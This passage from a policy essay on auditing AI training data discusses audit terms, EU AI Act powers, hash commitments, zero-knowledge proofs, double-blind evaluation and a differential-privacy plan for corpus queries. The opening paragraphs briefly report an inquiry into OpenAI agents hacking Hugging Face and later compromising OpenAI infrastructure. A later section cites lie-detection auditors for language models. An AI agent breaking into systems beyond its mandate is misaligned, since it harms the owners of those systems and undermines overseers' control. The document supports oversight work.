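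These terms are much better than an unrestricted veto, but "confidential information" could cover a lot, and Anthropic made the final decision and had chosen groups it already knew and trusted. The terms have not yet been tested in a hard case, such as a study that could seriously damage the company.

The outside inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had narrower terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answered seven agreed questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information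 except a general account of the inquiry's scope and terms.

In other ways, the investigators had much more access than Anthropic's partners. They read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, while the partners saw only summaries. They also took no payment from OpenAI. Most usefully, they could say whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported that nothing important was missing except where noted. Readers can't check this, but it would have been hard for OpenAI to remove a damaging finding quietly.

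An audit policy could combine the best parts of both arrangements by limiting the grounds for refusal and letting the auditor report every refused question by type. An outside referee could settle disputes, as the judge does in *Bartz*. The referee would see the developer's reasons in confidence, so the developer would not have to publish a secret to defend it. This would take time and money, and it would require finding a referee whom both sides trust.

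These rules don't help if the developer refuses to take part. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give a British AI safety institute its latest model for testing. Beers and Toner argue that legislation should be a backstop when owners turn down important research. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to open internal data to researchers vetted by the National Science Foundation.

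The EU's AI Act already gives regulators some of this power. Article 91 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation, which includes where the training data came from and how the provider filtered it. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request technical access, including to source code. Neither article expressly lets it search the corpus, so a request for counts would probably have to rely on Article 91. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

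Article 74 is stronger but covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Once the rules for those systems apply, providers must give national authorities full access to the training data, remotely where appropriate. These powers belong to public authorities and the experts they appoint, not to a publisher or university that wants to run its own audit.

### Proving that the developer queried the right corpus

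An auditor who receives only answers needs some evidence that they are true. Goyal and colleagues tested a related problem on 1,500 small classifiers, with a dishonest developer who sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, even with 1,400 queries per model and a larger detection program, but seeing the model's internal workings helped. A yes-or-no answer about a corpus is just as easy to fake, so more questions may not expose a developer whose false answers are consistent.

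The simplest protection is for the developer to commit to the corpus by publishing a hash of it when training ends. If the developer then deletes a document after learning what an auditor plans to ask, the corpus will no longer match the hash.

If the developer releases an ordinary hash of every training document, a publisher can hash its own novel and look for a match, which is membership inference without any queries. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash. A list of hashes also reveals the number of documents, which the developer can avoid by combining all the hashes into one.

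A commitment to a corpus does not prove that the model was trained on it. A trusted execution environment can attest that the approved program ran on the committed files, but the developer could have committed to the wrong files.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, close this gap using zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof is a short mathematical certificate that a calculation produced a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. Their method works as follows:

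1. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and the finished model's weights.
2. It proves that training on the committed data produced those weights.
3. The auditor sends a question in the form of a program.
4. The developer runs the program on the committed data, then publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. At the faster rate, proving one pass through 200,000 images in sequence would take 110 days. The whole procedure cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommendation system. Modern language models are far larger, so proving the full training of one with this method looks impractical.

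It would take much less work to prove only that the developer answered a question correctly from the committed corpus. To check that this corpus is the one the model was trained on, the auditor could get the model to repeat long passages from memory and ask whether the corpus contains them. If the model can recite an obscure web page that is missing from the corpus, that suggests the corpus is incomplete, and the developer should have to explain the gap. Passing this test would not prove that the corpus is complete.

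Proving that a query's answer is correct does not reduce what the answer leaks. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues promise that the verifier learns only the model's architecture and the output of the audit program, but if that output is a count, it is as useful for differencing as an unproven one.

### Embedded auditors and double-blind evaluation

A developer can let auditors work inside the company under a duty of secrecy, rather than restrict the questions they ask. They can read documents, follow up on surprises and notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. The public then sees only their conclusions, which may reveal less about the corpus than a long series of noisy counts.

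The main dispute is over what embedded auditors may publish. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies were discussing whether employees should observe the auditors and whether to bar auditors from working at two companies at once. To judge risk, auditors sometimes need information that a company considers secret, which has led to arguments and redactions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts have responded with their own conditions in a letter backed by the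 AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

Embedding an auditor in the company works best when the auditor has to explore, such as in a wide search for harmful content. It is less suitable when many outsiders each have one simple question, because a company can't host every publisher who wants to ask about a novel.

In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's confidential material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside trusted execution environments. The two evaluators, AVERI (a non-profit) and Singapore's AI safety institute, could not see the model's weights. Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses, so it couldn't prepare the model for the test.

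A double-blind test is hard to arrange. An ordinary trusted execution environment protects a single user from the company that owns the machine, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that a double-blind test has to protect two users from each other. The users can do this if they agree on a public program for the machine to run, but it is harder if each contributes secret code.

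For a corpus, the double-blind method would let an auditor hide a question from the developer, such as one that lists dangerous techniques the developer should not see. But the developer would then lose its strongest safeguard in an ordinary audit, which is reviewing the questions. It would have to rely entirely on automatic limits on privacy loss and output size. That might be acceptable for a few yes-or-no questions from a government, but it would be risky if an unknown auditor requested a detailed set of counts.

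The right arrangement depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection program. When the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, provided the program was large enough. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

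An auditor trying to detect lies by a language model scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a view of one internal layer, the auditor scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. These scores apply to the kind of lie used to train the detector. On new kinds of lies, even the auditor with the most data and access averaged only 0.67.

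The experiments did not vary access to training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about corpus audits, but they support negotiating the terms of an audit together. An auditor measuring broad proportions could accept noisier answers in exchange for more queries. One looking for something unforeseen might prefer two days of reading the corpus to a thousand count queries.

### A policy for ten questions

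Suppose a corpus contains 10 million web pages, some licensed novels, and conversations from a million chatbot accounts. The developer removes identical copies of web pages, then agrees to answer ten questions with a total privacy budget of ε = 1. The noise added to the answers protects one page or one account at a time.

| Question | Form of the answer | Share of ε | Noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
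| 1. How many of the 1,000 questions in a public test are in the corpus? | Exact, 0 to 1,000 | None | None |
| 2. Are any records from a known leak of hospital files in it? | Yes or no | None | None |
| 3. Is one named novel in it? | Yes or no | None | None |
| 4. Does any website supply more than 5% of the pages? | Yes or no | None | None |
| 5. Are there pages from any of 500 sites that forbade copying? | Yes or no | None | None |
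| 6. Are any pages newer than the published cut-off date? | Yes or no | None | None |
| 7. How many pages explain how to grow a listed pathogen? | Noisy, whole number up to 1,000 | 0.5 | Up to 6 |
| 8. How many pages seem to contain a social security number? | Noisy, nearest 10, up to 10,000 | 0.2 | Up to 15 |
| 9. How many pages are in Spanish? | Noisy, nearest 100,000, up to 10 million | 0.1 | Up to 30 |
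| 10. How many accounts discussed debt? | Noisy, nearest 100, up to 100,000 | 0.2 | Up to 15 |

The first answer can be exact because the test questions are already public and the count concerns no private person. It is also the only exact count, so an attacker has no other exact count to subtract from it. The answers to the yes-or-no questions are exact because noise would make them useless. If the corpus contains hospital records, the auditor learns only that it does, and a data protection regulator takes over.

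The pathogen count gets half of the privacy budget because such pages are rare. If there are 60, the auditor will usually see a number between 54 and 66. If the released number is 4, the auditor can't tell whether there are any and would need to ask a further yes-or-no question. The Spanish count gets only a tenth of the budget, but its noise is far too small to matter after rounding.

The noisy answers strongly protect individuals. Only the last question concerns accounts, so someone who thinks there is an even chance that a particular account discussed debt could become at most 55% confident that it did. The three noisy counts of web pages together use 0.8 of the budget, which could raise an even-odds guess about one page to 69%. These guarantees do not cover the first six answers. The developer has chosen to disclose those facts, and a yes about the novel or the hospital files could depend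 on a single record.

If "failed" is also a possible answer to each question, the ten answers together carry just under 55 bits, enough to encode a Social Security number. The developer's staff therefore write the code themselves and run it in a trusted execution environment, so that the auditor can check which version ran and that it used the committed corpus.

The answers also reveal some details of how the developer built the corpus, including the share of Spanish pages to within about half a percentage point. If this information is on the developer's list of secrets, the developer can give the exact answers to the auditor, who must keep them secret, and the public report can state only whether the developer followed its rules. If the developer refuses a question, the auditor can appeal to the referee, and the report names the type of question refused.

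A second auditor who asks the same ten questions gets the stored answers, so only new questions use more of the privacy budget. If the developer set a lifetime limit of ε = 2, it could allow one more audit of this size, after which the probability that a guess about a record is right could rise from 50% to as much as 88%. The developer should reserve that second audit for an auditor it did not choose.
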